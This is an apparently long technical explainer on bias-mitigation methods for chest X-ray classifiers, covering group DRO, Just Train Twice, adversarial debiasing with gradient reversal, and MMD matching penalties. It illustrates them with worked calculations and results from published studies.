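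| Method | Average F1 | F1, women with squamous cell carcinoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.765 | 0.250 |
| Focal loss (extra weight on hard examples) | 0.777 | 0.462 |
| Group DRO, $\alpha = 0$ | 0.804 | 0.526 |
| Group DRO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.759 | 0.333 |
| Group DRO, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.787 | 0.375 |
| Group DRO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.815 | 0.636 |
| Group DRO, $\alpha = 1.0$ | 0.787 | 0.316 |

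Johnny and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$, but the case for the penalty is weak. The best setting beats plain group DRO by 0.011, and the other three do worse than no penalty. As $\alpha$ increases, the scores do not rise to a peak and then fall, as they should if $\alpha$ were balancing two risks. Each setting has only one score, computed on an average of 19 validation scans per group, and Johnny and colleagues used the same scans to decide when to stop training.

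In the published equations, $\alpha$ does not appear in the group-weight update, and the penalty depends only on the group weights, so the penalty adds nothing to the gradient that trains the network. Either the code does more than the equations show, or much of the variation in the table is chance.

Batch size also matters, because a group missing from a batch counts as having zero loss, so its weight shrinks when the weights are rescaled. Johnny and colleagues used batches of eight scans. If they drew the scans at random, only about one batch in 19 would have included a woman with squamous cell carcinoma, and the weight of that group, which most needed help, would have fallen at nearly every step.

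## How does Just Train Twice choose which images to upweight?

Unlike group DRO, JTT needs no group labels for its training images. It upweights the images that an ordinary network misclassifies. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) builds on a finding by Sagawa and colleagues that regularised networks tend to make most of their errors in rare groups, so those errors can stand in for the missing group labels. The errors are a less reliable substitute on chest X-rays, because a network also misclassifies mislabelled or ambiguous images and may misclassify nearly every example of a rare condition.

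### Two rounds of training

JTT adds two hyperparameters to ordinary training, the length $T$ of the first round and the upweighting factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$. It works like this:

1. Train a first model with ERM for $T$ steps.
2. Run it on the training images and collect the ones it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each image in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other image once.
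4. Train a second model on the new set with ERM, and discard the first.

The second model therefore minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E} \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$, this is just ERM. Liu and colleagues chose 100 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA, both image datasets, and 6 for each of two text datasets. The Waterbirds error set held about 5% of the training images, but with 100 copies of each, those images made up roughly 85% of the second model's training data.

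JTT still needs some group labels because, as *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) points out, choosing the final model requires a validation set that has them.

### When to stop the first model

If $T$ is too large, the first model memorises its training data and the error set nearly empties. The last images left in it are those the network learns last, and many of them are likely to be mislabelled. If $T$ is too small, the model has not yet learned even the easy patterns, so its errors do little to identify the groups for which those patterns fail. At an intermediate $T$, it has learned that waterbirds usually appear on water but has not memorised the exceptions. Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 passes through the Waterbirds data. The second model's worst-group accuracy was high when $T$ was between 40 and 60 and lower on either side of that range. For CelebA,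 which is 34 times larger, they used a single pass.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the first model having learned the right wrong thing. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) considers a first model that predicts the background instead of the bird, apart from a small slip rate $\epsilon$. Call an image mismatched if its background points to the wrong bird, and let $m$ be the share of such images. Bayes' theorem then gives

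$$P(\text{mismatched} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{m(1-\epsilon)}{m(1-\epsilon) + (1-m)\,\epsilon}$$

With $m = 5\%$, mismatched images make up 84% of the errors if the slip rate is 1%, 50% if it is 5%, and 17% if it is 20%. The error set identifies the mismatched images well only if the model follows the shortcut closely and makes few other mistakes.

The same thing might happen to a lesser extent with chest X-rays. A network that predicted "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR from age alone would label everyone under 40 healthy and everyone older ill, because the prevalence of "No Finding" drops below 50% at age 40. Its error set would include every ill patient under 40, the group that the underdiagnosis study found at greatest risk of being missed. Real networks also detect a good deal of disease, so only some of their errors come from relying on age, and it is hard to know in advance how many.

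### What the error sets contained

Liu and colleagues tested JTT on four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task on which group DRO had done well. The table shows worst-group test accuracy for three training methods. It also shows the share of the worst group's training examples that were in the error set (recall), and the worst group's share of the error set (precision) and of all the training data. All figures are percentages.

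| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | Recall | Precision | Share of training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 87.5 | 19.1 | 1.2 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 94.7 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 67.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 96.9 | 7.8 | 0.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, but it lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Part of the gain came from comparing JTT with a lightly tuned ERM baseline. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method on the same four datasets. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 79.7%, above JTT's 75.6%. Averaged over the datasets, ERM reached 73.5% and JTT 74.1%. Sampling the classes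 equally often, which also needs no group labels in training, reached 76.2%.

The make-up of the error sets helps explain that last figure. Recall was high but precision was low, so most of the images that JTT upweighted came from outside the worst group. For Waterbirds, multiplying each group's size by its over-representation in the error set gives a rough breakdown: about 19% waterbirds on land (the worst group), 27% landbirds on water and 53% waterbirds on water. In that largest group, the background predicts the correct label, and ERM was already 96.3% accurate on test images. In CelebA, about 85% of the error set had blond hair, compared with 15% of the training data.

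Liu and colleagues suspect that the error set includes waterbirds on water because of label imbalance. Only 23% of the training images are waterbirds, so an undertrained network tends to classify images as landbirds. The extra weight on the rarer label helped. Worst-group accuracy fell from JTT's 86.7% to 80.7% when they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, and it was 75.9% when they used the true group labels to upweight only the birds on mismatched backgrounds.

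They also swapped every image in the Waterbirds error set for a random image from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The particular images hardly mattered as long as each of the four groups kept its share. A coarser swap, which preserved only the numbers of matched and mismatched images, did much worse, probably because a random matched image is usually a landbird on land, so the swap undid the extra weight on waterbirds. JTT therefore seems to work on Waterbirds mainly by guessing good group weights, rather than by finding individually informative images.

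### Methods that keep changing the weights

JTT computes its error set once. An older approach, CVaR DRO, recomputes the set throughout training. It minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training images that currently have the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i), y_i\big), \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1$$

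This objective resembles that of group DRO, but it weights individual images instead of groups. The cap on $q_i$ spreads the weight over at least $\alpha n$ images. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and 1,000 images, the 200 with the highest loss share all the weight. Minimising their average loss is attractive because no group that makes up at least a fifth of the data can have a higher average loss, whichever images it contains.

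In the tests by Liu and colleagues, CVaR DRO improved on ERM by 17 points on CelebA but by only about 3 points or less on the other three datasets. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of CVaR DRO's high-loss set varied between 1% and 10% during training, while its share of JTT's error set was a steady 19%. At some points the high-loss set included only a fifth of that group. On CelebA, the best $\alpha$ was so small that the high-loss set included 13% of the worst group, while JTT's error set included 95%.

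To test whether the recomputing was to blame, the Just Train Twice paper modified JTT to rebuild the error set from the second model's own mistakes. Rebuilding it every 10 or 20 passes through Waterbirds gave worst-group accuracies of 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively. Rebuilding it every 30 or 50 passes gave 86.8% and 88.6%, no worse than leaving the set fixed. Frequent updates therefore seem to be the problem. The paper leaves the reason open, but an obvious possibility is that a group's loss falls once its images get extra weight, so they drop out of the set and the network starts to neglect them again.

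Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) also changes its weights during training, but it restricts which images they can favour. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train the classifier against a second model, the adversary, which receives each example's features and its label and outputs a number $f_\phi(x_i, y_i)$ between 0 and 1. The weight of example $i$ is

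$$w_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_\phi(x_j, y_j)}$$

The classifier minimises the weighted loss, while the adversary adjusts the weights to increase it. Every example keeps a weight of at least 1. A simple adversary can raise the weights only in regions defined by simple rules, such as "positive label and low values of this feature", so it can't easily isolate scattered errors. Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary worked best on their three tabular datasets. They used no group labels in training or tuning, and chose settings by overall AUROC.

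With ARL, the lowest AUROC of any group rose from 0.867 to 0.881 on census income data and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law school records. It fell from 0.674 to 0.658 on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending whose labels are known to be unreliable. Like JTT, ARL also tends to upweight examples with the rare label. In the income data, 23% of people are in the high-income class, and ARL's adversary gave all of them extra weight, including those the classifier already got right.

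### A rare condition: pneumothorax

CivilComments is an extreme example of JTT upweighting the rare label. Idrissi and colleagues count 11.3% of its training comments as toxic. At that share, toxic comments could be at most 8.8 times as common in JTT's error set as in the training data. Toxic comments that mentioned a demographic group were about 8.5 times as common, while non-toxic ones appeared at less than a tenth of their usual rate. Together with the recall of 96.9%, these figures imply that the error set held about 11% of the training data. The first model had apparently labelled almost every comment non-toxic, so JTT in effect counted the toxic ones six times.

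Pneumothorax is rarer still. Zhang and colleagues count it on 3.41% of MIMIC-CXR images. With so few positives, an early model may not give any image a score above 0.5. If it calls every image negative, its errors are exactly the positive images, so JTT upweights the whole positive class regardless of group. This is an inference from the 3.41% figure, not an experimental result.

Out of 1,000 images, about 34 show a pneumothorax and 966 do not. Counting each positive 10 times gives roughly 340 positives alongside the same 966 negatives, so the apparent prevalence is 26%. In general, if the true prevalence is $\pi$, the second model trains on data with prevalence

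$$\pi' = \frac{\lambda_{\text{up}}\,\pi}{\lambda_{\text{up}}\,\pi + (1 - \pi)}$$

which is 6.6%, 26% or 64% for $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ = 2, 10 or 50. Zhang and colleagues included all three values in their search. Because a calibrated model's average score equals the prevalence, a well-fitted second model's average predicted risk over its upweighted training set rises to the same 6.6%, 26% or 64%.

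Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, use a general form of this formula to adjust a single score from one prevalence to another. With an image's true risk in place of $\pi$, it gives:

| True risk | Score, $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 2$ | Score, $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 10$ | Score, $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 50$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% | 34% |
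| 3.41% | 6.6% | 26% | 64% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 93% |

The average score would be lower over ordinary patients, whose positives count only once, than over the upweighted data. For a real model, it would fall between 3.41%, the average for a perfect model, and 6.6%, 26% or 64%, which it would reach only if the model could not tell one image from another.

Upweighting of this kind would not change how a well-fitted model ranks the images, so its AUROC would stay the same, but its error rates at a fixed threshold would change. With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 50$, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of only 2%. The distortion also differs between groups, even though the weight is the same for everyone. Pneumothorax appears on 1.81% of Black patients' images and 4.04% of White patients'. With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 10$, images at those average risks would score 16% and 30%, so a difference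 of about 2 percentage points becomes one of 14. Dividing the odds of every score by $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ would correct these distortions, provided the error set was exactly the positive class.

ARL could produce nearly the same weighting. If its adversary output 1 for every positive image and 0 for every negative one, each positive would get a weight of $1 + 1/0.0341 \approx 30$, and positives would carry 52% of the total weight.

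### Images that are wrong or ambiguous

A misclassified image may come from a neglected group, but it may also have the wrong label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often labels are wrong in ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, using human relabelling of its 50,000 validation images. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all the images, 28% of those that one ordinary network misclassified, and 61% of those that all 66 tested networks misclassified. A further 26% of this last group had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so more than one answer was defensible. The 28% is the closer comparison for JTT, which draws its error set from a single network's mistakes on training images. Labels that a program extracts from radiology reports also contain errors.

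In *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, Lee and colleagues (2022) randomly flipped training labels to test how label noise affects JTT. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 84.6% with clean labels to 56.5% with 10% of the labels flipped and 6.0% with 20% flipped. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell only from 68.7% with clean labels to 64.9% with 20% flipped. At that noise level, JTT's average accuracy was 13.5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

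An example suggests why. Suppose 20 of 100 similar images are mislabelled, and the first model classifies all 100 correctly. The 20 mislabelled images count as errors because the model's predictions disagree with their labels. At the $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ of 100 that Liu and colleagues chose, they weigh as much as 2,000 images, against 80 for the correctly labelled ones, and the second model learns the wrong answer. Wrong labels outweigh right ones when their share exceeds $1/(1 + \lambda_{\text{up}})$, which is 33% for a factor of 2, 9% for 10 and 2% for 50.

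*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) explains that making the first model more robust to label noise does not help. A robust model predicts the correct class for a mislabelled image, but this prediction differs from the label, so the image goes into the error set. Most such images come from the largest groups. On Waterbirds, 10% noise would mislabel about 456 images of birds on matching backgrounds, while the two mismatched groups together contain 240 images.

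Ambiguity causes a related problem even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose that of all the X-rays that look like a given one, a fraction $r$ are positive. Suppose also that the first model has not memorised its training images, so that it makes the same prediction for all the lookalikes. If it predicts negative, every positive among them enters the error set, and if it predicts positive, every negative does. The score that minimises the second model's weighted loss then has odds

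$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if the first model predicts negative} \\ 1/\lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if the first model predicts positive} \end{cases}$$

JTT pushes every uncertain score away from the first model's prediction. With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 10$, an image with a true risk of 30% would score 0.81, and one with a true risk of 70% would score 0.19. This damages both ranking and calibration, and no single correction can undo it without the first model's predictions. The effect would be milder if the second model were too inflexible to reproduce the first model's decision boundary.

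On Waterbirds, a bird either is a waterbird or isn't, so $r$ is 0 or 1 and no finite weight changes the formula's result. A "No Finding" label is often less certain because it depends on how a radiologist worded a report. This may partly explain why JTT produced more poorly calibrated "No Finding" scores than balanced training did in Zhang and colleagues' study. The effect could be larger for small groups. In an experiment on small photographs, *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) found that even a low rate of label errors affected a minority group's calibration, while the majority's stayed stable until about a quarter of the labels were wrong.

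Oh and colleagues propose upweighting the images the first model is unsure about, whether or not it classified them correctly. Their version kept a worst-group accuracy of 83.2% on Waterbirds with 20% of the labels flipped. It should also distort calibration less, because the weight depends on the image and not on its label. Positives and negatives that look alike get the same extra weight, so the odds of a positive label stay the same.

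## How do adversarial debiasing and matching penalties hide a patient's group?

Group DRO and JTT change how much each image counts in training. Adversarial debiasing and matching penalties instead add a term to the loss that penalizes the network for behaving differently across groups. The reasoning is that a classifier can't treat two groups differently if its scores contain no information about the patient's group.

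After ordinary training, a network's features reveal a lot about a patient's age and sex, even though the network isn't given either. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CheXpert to detect pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). A separate classifier given only a network's features could distinguish men from women with an AUROC of 0.98. Across many "No Finding" models, Yang and colleagues found larger age gaps in false-positive rates where the features revealed more about age, with a correlation of 0.82. That doesn't prove that the networks use age to decide. Parikh and colleagues point out that if a disease is more common in one group, features that describe only the disease will still reveal something about the group.

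### A game between two networks

Write $z = f_\theta(x)$ for the features that the backbone computes from an image, and $s = h_w(z)$ for the score. The adversary is a second, usually small, network with parameters $\phi$. It receives the features or the score and outputs a probability for each group. Training has two goals that pull against each other:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \max_{\phi}\ \Big[\, L_{\text{diag}}(\theta, w) - \lambda\, L_{\text{group}}(\theta, \phi) \,\Big]$$

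$L_{\text{diag}}$ is the usual diagnostic loss and $L_{\text{group}}$ is the cross-entropy of the adversary's guesses about the group. The adversary can only increase the bracket by making $L_{\text{group}}$ small, so it learns to recognise the group. The classifier decreases the bracket by diagnosing well and by making $L_{\text{group}}$ large, so it learns to diagnose from features that give the adversary little to work with. The penalty weight is λ. (If the adversary reads the score, $L_{\text{group}}$ depends on $w$ as well.)

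With two equally common groups, an adversary that has learned nothing gives each a probability of one half, and its loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. An adversary that always made the best possible use of the features would have a loss of $H(G \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the group that remains once the features are known. The classifier would then be minimising

$$L_{\text{diag}} + \lambda\, I(Z; G) - \lambda\, H(G)$$

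where $I(Z;G) = H(G) - H(G \mid Z)$ is the mutual information between features and group. It is zero only if the features are independent of the group, and $H(G)$ is a constant that training can't affect. In theory, then, the game removes group information at a price of λ per unit. Real adversaries are never the best possible, and most of the method's troubles start there.

### Gradient reversal

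The usual way to play the game in a single training run is a gradient reversal layer, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced. The layer sits between the backbone and the adversary and has no parameters to train. One training step goes like this:

1. The backbone turns a batch of images into features.
2. The diagnostic layer receives the features, and so does the adversary. The reversal layer passes them on unchanged.
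3. Each of the two networks makes its predictions, which give the two losses.
4. The adversary's parameters move in the direction that lowers the group loss, as in ordinary training.
5. On the way back to the backbone, the reversal layer multiplies the gradient of the group loss by $-\lambda$. The backbone adds this to the gradient of the diagnostic loss and takes one step against the sum.

Suppose a feature helps predict both the diagnosis and the group, and raising it slightly changes the diagnostic loss at a rate of −0.2 and the group loss at a rate of −0.5. With λ = 0.1, the combined gradient is −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15, so the step still raises the feature. With λ = 1, the gradient is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the step lowers the feature even though that makes the diagnosis worse. The step changes direction at λ = 0.4. After training, the adversary is no longer needed, and the classifier takes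 only the image as input.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, gave the method its common name, DANN. They wanted a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as book reviews, to work on another, unlabelled kind, such as film reviews. A theorem from earlier work bounds the error on the new data by the sum of three terms: the error on the old data, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two kinds apart, and a term that is small only if some single classifier does well on both. Fairness researchers replaced the two kinds of data with groups of patients. Because they have labels for every group, they can choose a kind of alignment that Ganin and colleagues could not use.

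### Scores or features, overall or within each diagnosis

Papers often say that a method removes group information without specifying what it is removed from or in what sense. A method can remove it from the final score or from the internal features. It can also remove it overall, so that $Z$ is independent of $G$, or only among patients with the same true label, so that $Z$ is independent of $G$ given $Y$.

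| | Overall | Within each diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Scores** | Adversary that reads the score | Adversary that reads the score and the true label; MeanMatch; MMDMatch |
| **Features** | DANN | Conditional DANN |

Unlike DANN, conditional DANN has an adversary that takes the diagnosis into account. The adversaries that read the classifier's score come from *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Wadsworth, Vera and Piech, 2018), which built versions with and without the diagnosis. It simplified a design that *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) had applied to census data and word analogies.

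Aligning the features is a stronger requirement than aligning the score. The score depends only on the features, so if they are independent of the group, the score is too. But the score can be independent of the group even when the features aren't, because the final layer can discard features that reveal the group. The choice between overall and within-diagnosis alignment matters more for patients. Parikh and colleagues explain that overall alignment implies demographic parity, where the classifier gives the same share of positive predictions in every group, while within-diagnosis alignment implies equalised odds.

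Demographic parity would require the classifier to call the same share of the youngest and oldest MIMIC-CXR patients healthy, which guarantees errors because 63% of the youngest and 23% of the oldest have no finding. An adversary that receives only the score would penalize even a perfect classifier. If training draws equally from these two age groups and the scores match the labels exactly, this adversary can be right 70% of the time by predicting "young" for every healthy patient and "old" for every ill one. An adversary that also receives the true label can reach 70% too, but it could do so from the label alone. The score gives it no further information about age, so training does not push the classifier to change.

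Aligning groups overall can also match the wrong patients. *Transfer Adaptation Learning*, a 2019 survey of domain adaptation, describes the objection that a single domain discriminator aligns two whole distributions but ignores the clusters within them. A network trained against such a discriminator could align two age groups overall while giving some ill patients over 80 the features of healthy patients under 40.

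Aligning features within each diagnosis has a subtler flaw, which Parikh and colleagues illustrate with disease severity. If 60% of men with edema have a severe case but only 30% of women with edema do, alignment still requires the two groups' features to have the same distribution. Some severe cases in men must then share features with mild cases in women, so the same features can correspond to different severities depending on the patient's sex.

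For their main result, Wadsworth and colleagues used the adversary that reads only the score, which targets demographic parity. They trained the model on 8,230 records from the COMPAS reoffending data, with λ = 1. Adding the adversary reduced the gap between Black and White defendants from 0.21 to 0.02 in the share called high-risk, from 0.27 to 0.02 in the false negative rate and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the false positive rate. AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.70.

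It looks as if one adversary achieved demographic parity and equalised odds together, which should be impossible when prevalence differs. But the conflict can be small. If two groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates, their shares of positive predictions differ by

$$(\pi_a - \pi_b)\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

In the version of COMPAS that Parikh and colleagues used, the two groups' reoffending rates are 39% and 52%. For a classifier that is right 70% of the time, TPR − FPR is roughly 0.4, so its positive prediction rates for the two groups would differ by about 5 percentage points. For "No Finding" in the youngest and oldest MIMIC-CXR patients, the same classifier would give a difference of 16 points. The COMPAS result is therefore a poor guide to how an overall adversary would affect age gaps in chest X-rays. Zhang and colleagues cite Wadsworth and colleagues for the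 adversary in their chest X-ray comparison, but they use it to enforce independence within each diagnosis.

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of alignment after removing half the positive examples from the group with the lower prevalence. When predicting high-level occupations from Dutch census records, overall alignment by sex cut the gap in positive predictions from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the equalised-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. With within-outcome alignment, the equalised-odds gap was 0.03. For edema on CheXpert, where prevalence differed between groups by only about 10 percentage points, overall alignment reduced the equalised-odds gap from 0.10 to 0.05, and within-outcome alignment reduced it to 0.02.

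### Matching penalties

A matching penalty replaces the adversary with a formula that directly measures the difference between groups in each batch, so there is no second network to train.

MeanMatch compares average scores. For each diagnosis, it penalises the difference between a group's average score and the average over all groups. In squared form, the penalty is

$$\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}}\ \sum_{g}\ \Big( \mathbb{E}[S \mid Y = y, G = g] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid Y = y] \Big)^2$$

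The matching penalty is zero exactly when the classifier satisfies probabilistic equalised odds, meaning that patients with the same true label have the same average score in each group. But equal averages don't guarantee equal error rates at a threshold, because one group's scores may be more spread out.

MMDMatch compares the whole distributions, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This relies on a kernel $k(s, t)$, a function that measures how similar two scores are. If $s$ and $s'$ are independent draws from distribution $P$, and $t$ and $t'$ are independent draws from $Q$, then

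$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(s, s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t, t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s, t)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the last is the average similarity between them. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the terms cancel. A common choice for $k$ is the Gaussian kernel, $k(s,t) = \exp\!\big(-(s-t)^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)$, which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$.

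Suppose all the patients have the disease. In group A, half score 0.4 and half score 0.6. In group B, half score 0.2 and half score 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so the MeanMatch penalty is zero. But at a threshold of 0.7, the classifier detects the disease in half the patients in group B and none in group A.

With σ = 0.2, scores that differ by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 have similarities of 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011.

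- **Within A**, half of all pairs are identical and half differ by 0.2, so the average similarity is (1 + 0.607)/2 = 0.803.
- **Within B**, half are identical and half differ by 0.6, which gives (1 + 0.011)/2 = 0.506.
- **Between A and B**, half differ by 0.2 and half by 0.4, which gives (0.607 + 0.135)/2 = 0.371.

The squared MMD is 0.803 + 0.506 − 2 × 0.371 = 0.567, so MMDMatch detects the difference in spread. The result depends on the kernel. With the linear kernel $k(s,t) = st$, all three averages are 0.25 and the MMD is zero. The linear kernel always reduces the squared MMD to the squared difference in means, which is the MeanMatch penalty. A Gaussian kernel with σ = 2 gives 0.0003, because at that width the kernel treats all four scores as nearly the same. With σ = 0.02, the penalty is 1.0, but every pair of different scores has a similarity close to zero. Moving a score slightly then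 changes the penalty very little, so the network gets no useful direction for bringing the groups together.

Parikh and colleagues found on the Dutch census data that matching means can leave a larger equalised-odds gap than ordinary training. With λ = 100, the differences between the sexes in average score within each outcome fell from 0.041 and 0.028 to zero, but the equalised-odds gap was 0.081, compared with 0.055 for ordinary training. Aligning the full distribution of scores within each outcome reduced the equalised-odds gap to 0.024.

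Any penalty applied within diagnoses also needs enough patients from each combination of group and diagnosis in a batch. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 64 images with all groups equally represented, so each of the four age groups had 16. Only 2.9% of MIMIC-CXR images from patients over 80 are positive for pneumothorax. If images are drawn at random within each group, about 62% of batches contain no pneumothorax-positive image from this group, and most of the rest contain one. An average over one image is a very noisy estimate, and spread cannot be estimated from a single score.

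### Why adversarial training is unstable

Ordinary training minimizes a fixed loss, but in adversarial debiasing each network's updates change the loss for the other. In a toy version, let $r$ be how much higher the classifier scores older patients than younger ones, and let $b$ be the adversary's estimate of that difference. The classifier changes $r$ to reduce the product $rb$, and the adversary changes $b$ to increase it. Both should settle at zero. But if they take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step multiplies $r^2 + b^2$ by 1.01, so the pair circles zero in swings that are 1.6 times as large after 100 steps. In a real network, the diagnostic loss helps damp these swings, but a large λ weakens the damping.

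Cross-entropy also rewards the classifier more for making the current adversary wrong than for hiding the group. An adversary that assigns 99% probability to the wrong group has a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for one that assigns 50% to each group. The classifier can cause such errors by giving men the features that the adversary associates with women, and vice versa. The group is then as visible as before, and the adversary only has to reverse its rule to detect it.

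The training signal for hiding the group is also weakest when the group is most obvious, as sex is in the features of an ordinary chest X-ray network. The gradient at the adversary's output is proportional to one minus the probability it gives to the correct group, which is 0.01 when the adversary is 99% sure and right, and 0.99 when it is 99% sure and wrong. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that this weak signal can occur early in training and mention a known remedy, replacing the adversarial part of the gradient with that of a different loss. One unusual example can also produce a huge gradient. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a speech-synthesis paper, describes clipping the adversary's gradient at a maximum value to prevent this.

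An adversary that takes one number as input is easier to train than one that takes a long list of features. Wadsworth and colleagues also tried an adversary on a hidden layer and found it less stable and harder to tune, with no benefit. Matching penalties prevent the classifier and adversary from circling each other, since there is no adversary to train.

### A defeated adversary proves little

Suppose training ends with the adversary guessing at chance. The features may have lost all trace of the group. But the adversary may also have been too small to read what is there, or it may have fallen behind a classifier that kept changing. The way to find out is to train a fresh classifier, called a probe:

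1. Freeze the trained network and compute the features of a set of patients.
2. Train a new classifier to predict the group from those features, with nothing working against it.
3. Measure its AUROC on other patients. A value of 0.5 means that this probe found nothing.

Testing within-diagnosis alignment requires running the probe separately on patients with and without the condition. A probe run on all patients together should beat chance whenever prevalence differs between groups, as the 70% in the age example shows.

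The idea dates back to DANN, for which Ganin and colleagues measured the distance between two kinds of data as $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, where ε is the error of a separately trained classifier. An error of 50% gives a distance of 0, and an error of 10% gives 1.6. The gap between adversary and probe became well known through *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), which tried to hide people's race, gender or age from a network reading their tweets. Classifiers trained afterwards were 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the adversaries. Increasing the adversary's size from 300 units to 1,000 still left a gap of 4 to 7 points.

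Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this kind in *10 Years of Fair Representations*. They compared eight methods on six datasets of tabular records, including COMPAS and census income data. For each pairing of method and dataset, they split the data 15 times, chose the network's settings by random search, and retrained the network at 11 penalty strengths, from no penalty to the penalty alone. They gave the features from the second-to-last layer to an automated machine-learning program, which searched for the best way to predict the protected attribute. In all, they trained about 225,000 models and ran the program about 110,000 times.

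At high penalty strengths, the program guessed the group little better than chance against the four methods that add randomness to the features or round them to a few values. Against the other four, it stayed well above chance at many or all strengths. Those four included a gradient-reversal classifier and Deep Domain Confusion, a matching method, so both families failed to hide the group. On COMPAS, the gradient-reversal classifier made fair decisions while its features still revealed the group. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak final classifier can look fair because it predicts poorly. However, they chose each network's settings with the penalty switched off. Adversarial training is sensitive to such settings, so better tuning might have hidden more of the group information.

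They also offer a theorem. If every layer is deterministic and maps different inputs to different outputs, the input can in principle be recovered from the features, and

$$I(Z; G) = I(X; G)$$

No amount of training could then remove any information. However, the theorem does not cover layers that merge inputs. A layer narrower than the one before it can do this, and so can ReLU, the most common activation function, which turns every negative number into zero. The 121-layer networks in chest X-ray studies use ReLU and also average over regions of the image. Information may also survive in a form that no practical probe could extract. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. When Cerrato and colleagues tried gradient reversal with ReLU, it did not consistently remove the information either.

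### Probing chest X-ray networks

Two years later, Parikh and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CheXpert. They trained DANN and conditional DANN at eight penalty strengths with five random starting points each, and they tried 51 configurations of other methods on edema. Their probes included logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The table shows how well the probes recovered sex from edema classifiers' features.

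| Training | AUROC for edema | Probe AUROC for sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| DANN | 0.842 | 0.950 |
| Conditional DANN | 0.845 | 0.952 |
| MMD penalty on features, five settings | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
| Normalising flow, aligned within diagnosis | 0.834 | 0.596 |

The rows come from several experiments with different numbers of runs, so small differences mean little. The two adversarial methods left sex almost as easy to detect as ordinary training did. The MMD penalty hid it much better but somewhat reduced diagnostic accuracy. Normalising flows, which are invertible networks that map each group's features onto a shared distribution, came closest to hiding sex while preserving accuracy.

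In theory, conditional DANN gives equalised odds and DANN does not. In these runs, the average equalised-odds gap was 0.074 for conditional DANN and 0.033 for DANN, with a standard deviation of 0.025 for both. Neither method achieved the alignment it aims for, so the theory doesn't predict which should have the smaller gap. For the same reason, a small gap is not evidence that a method hid the patient's group.

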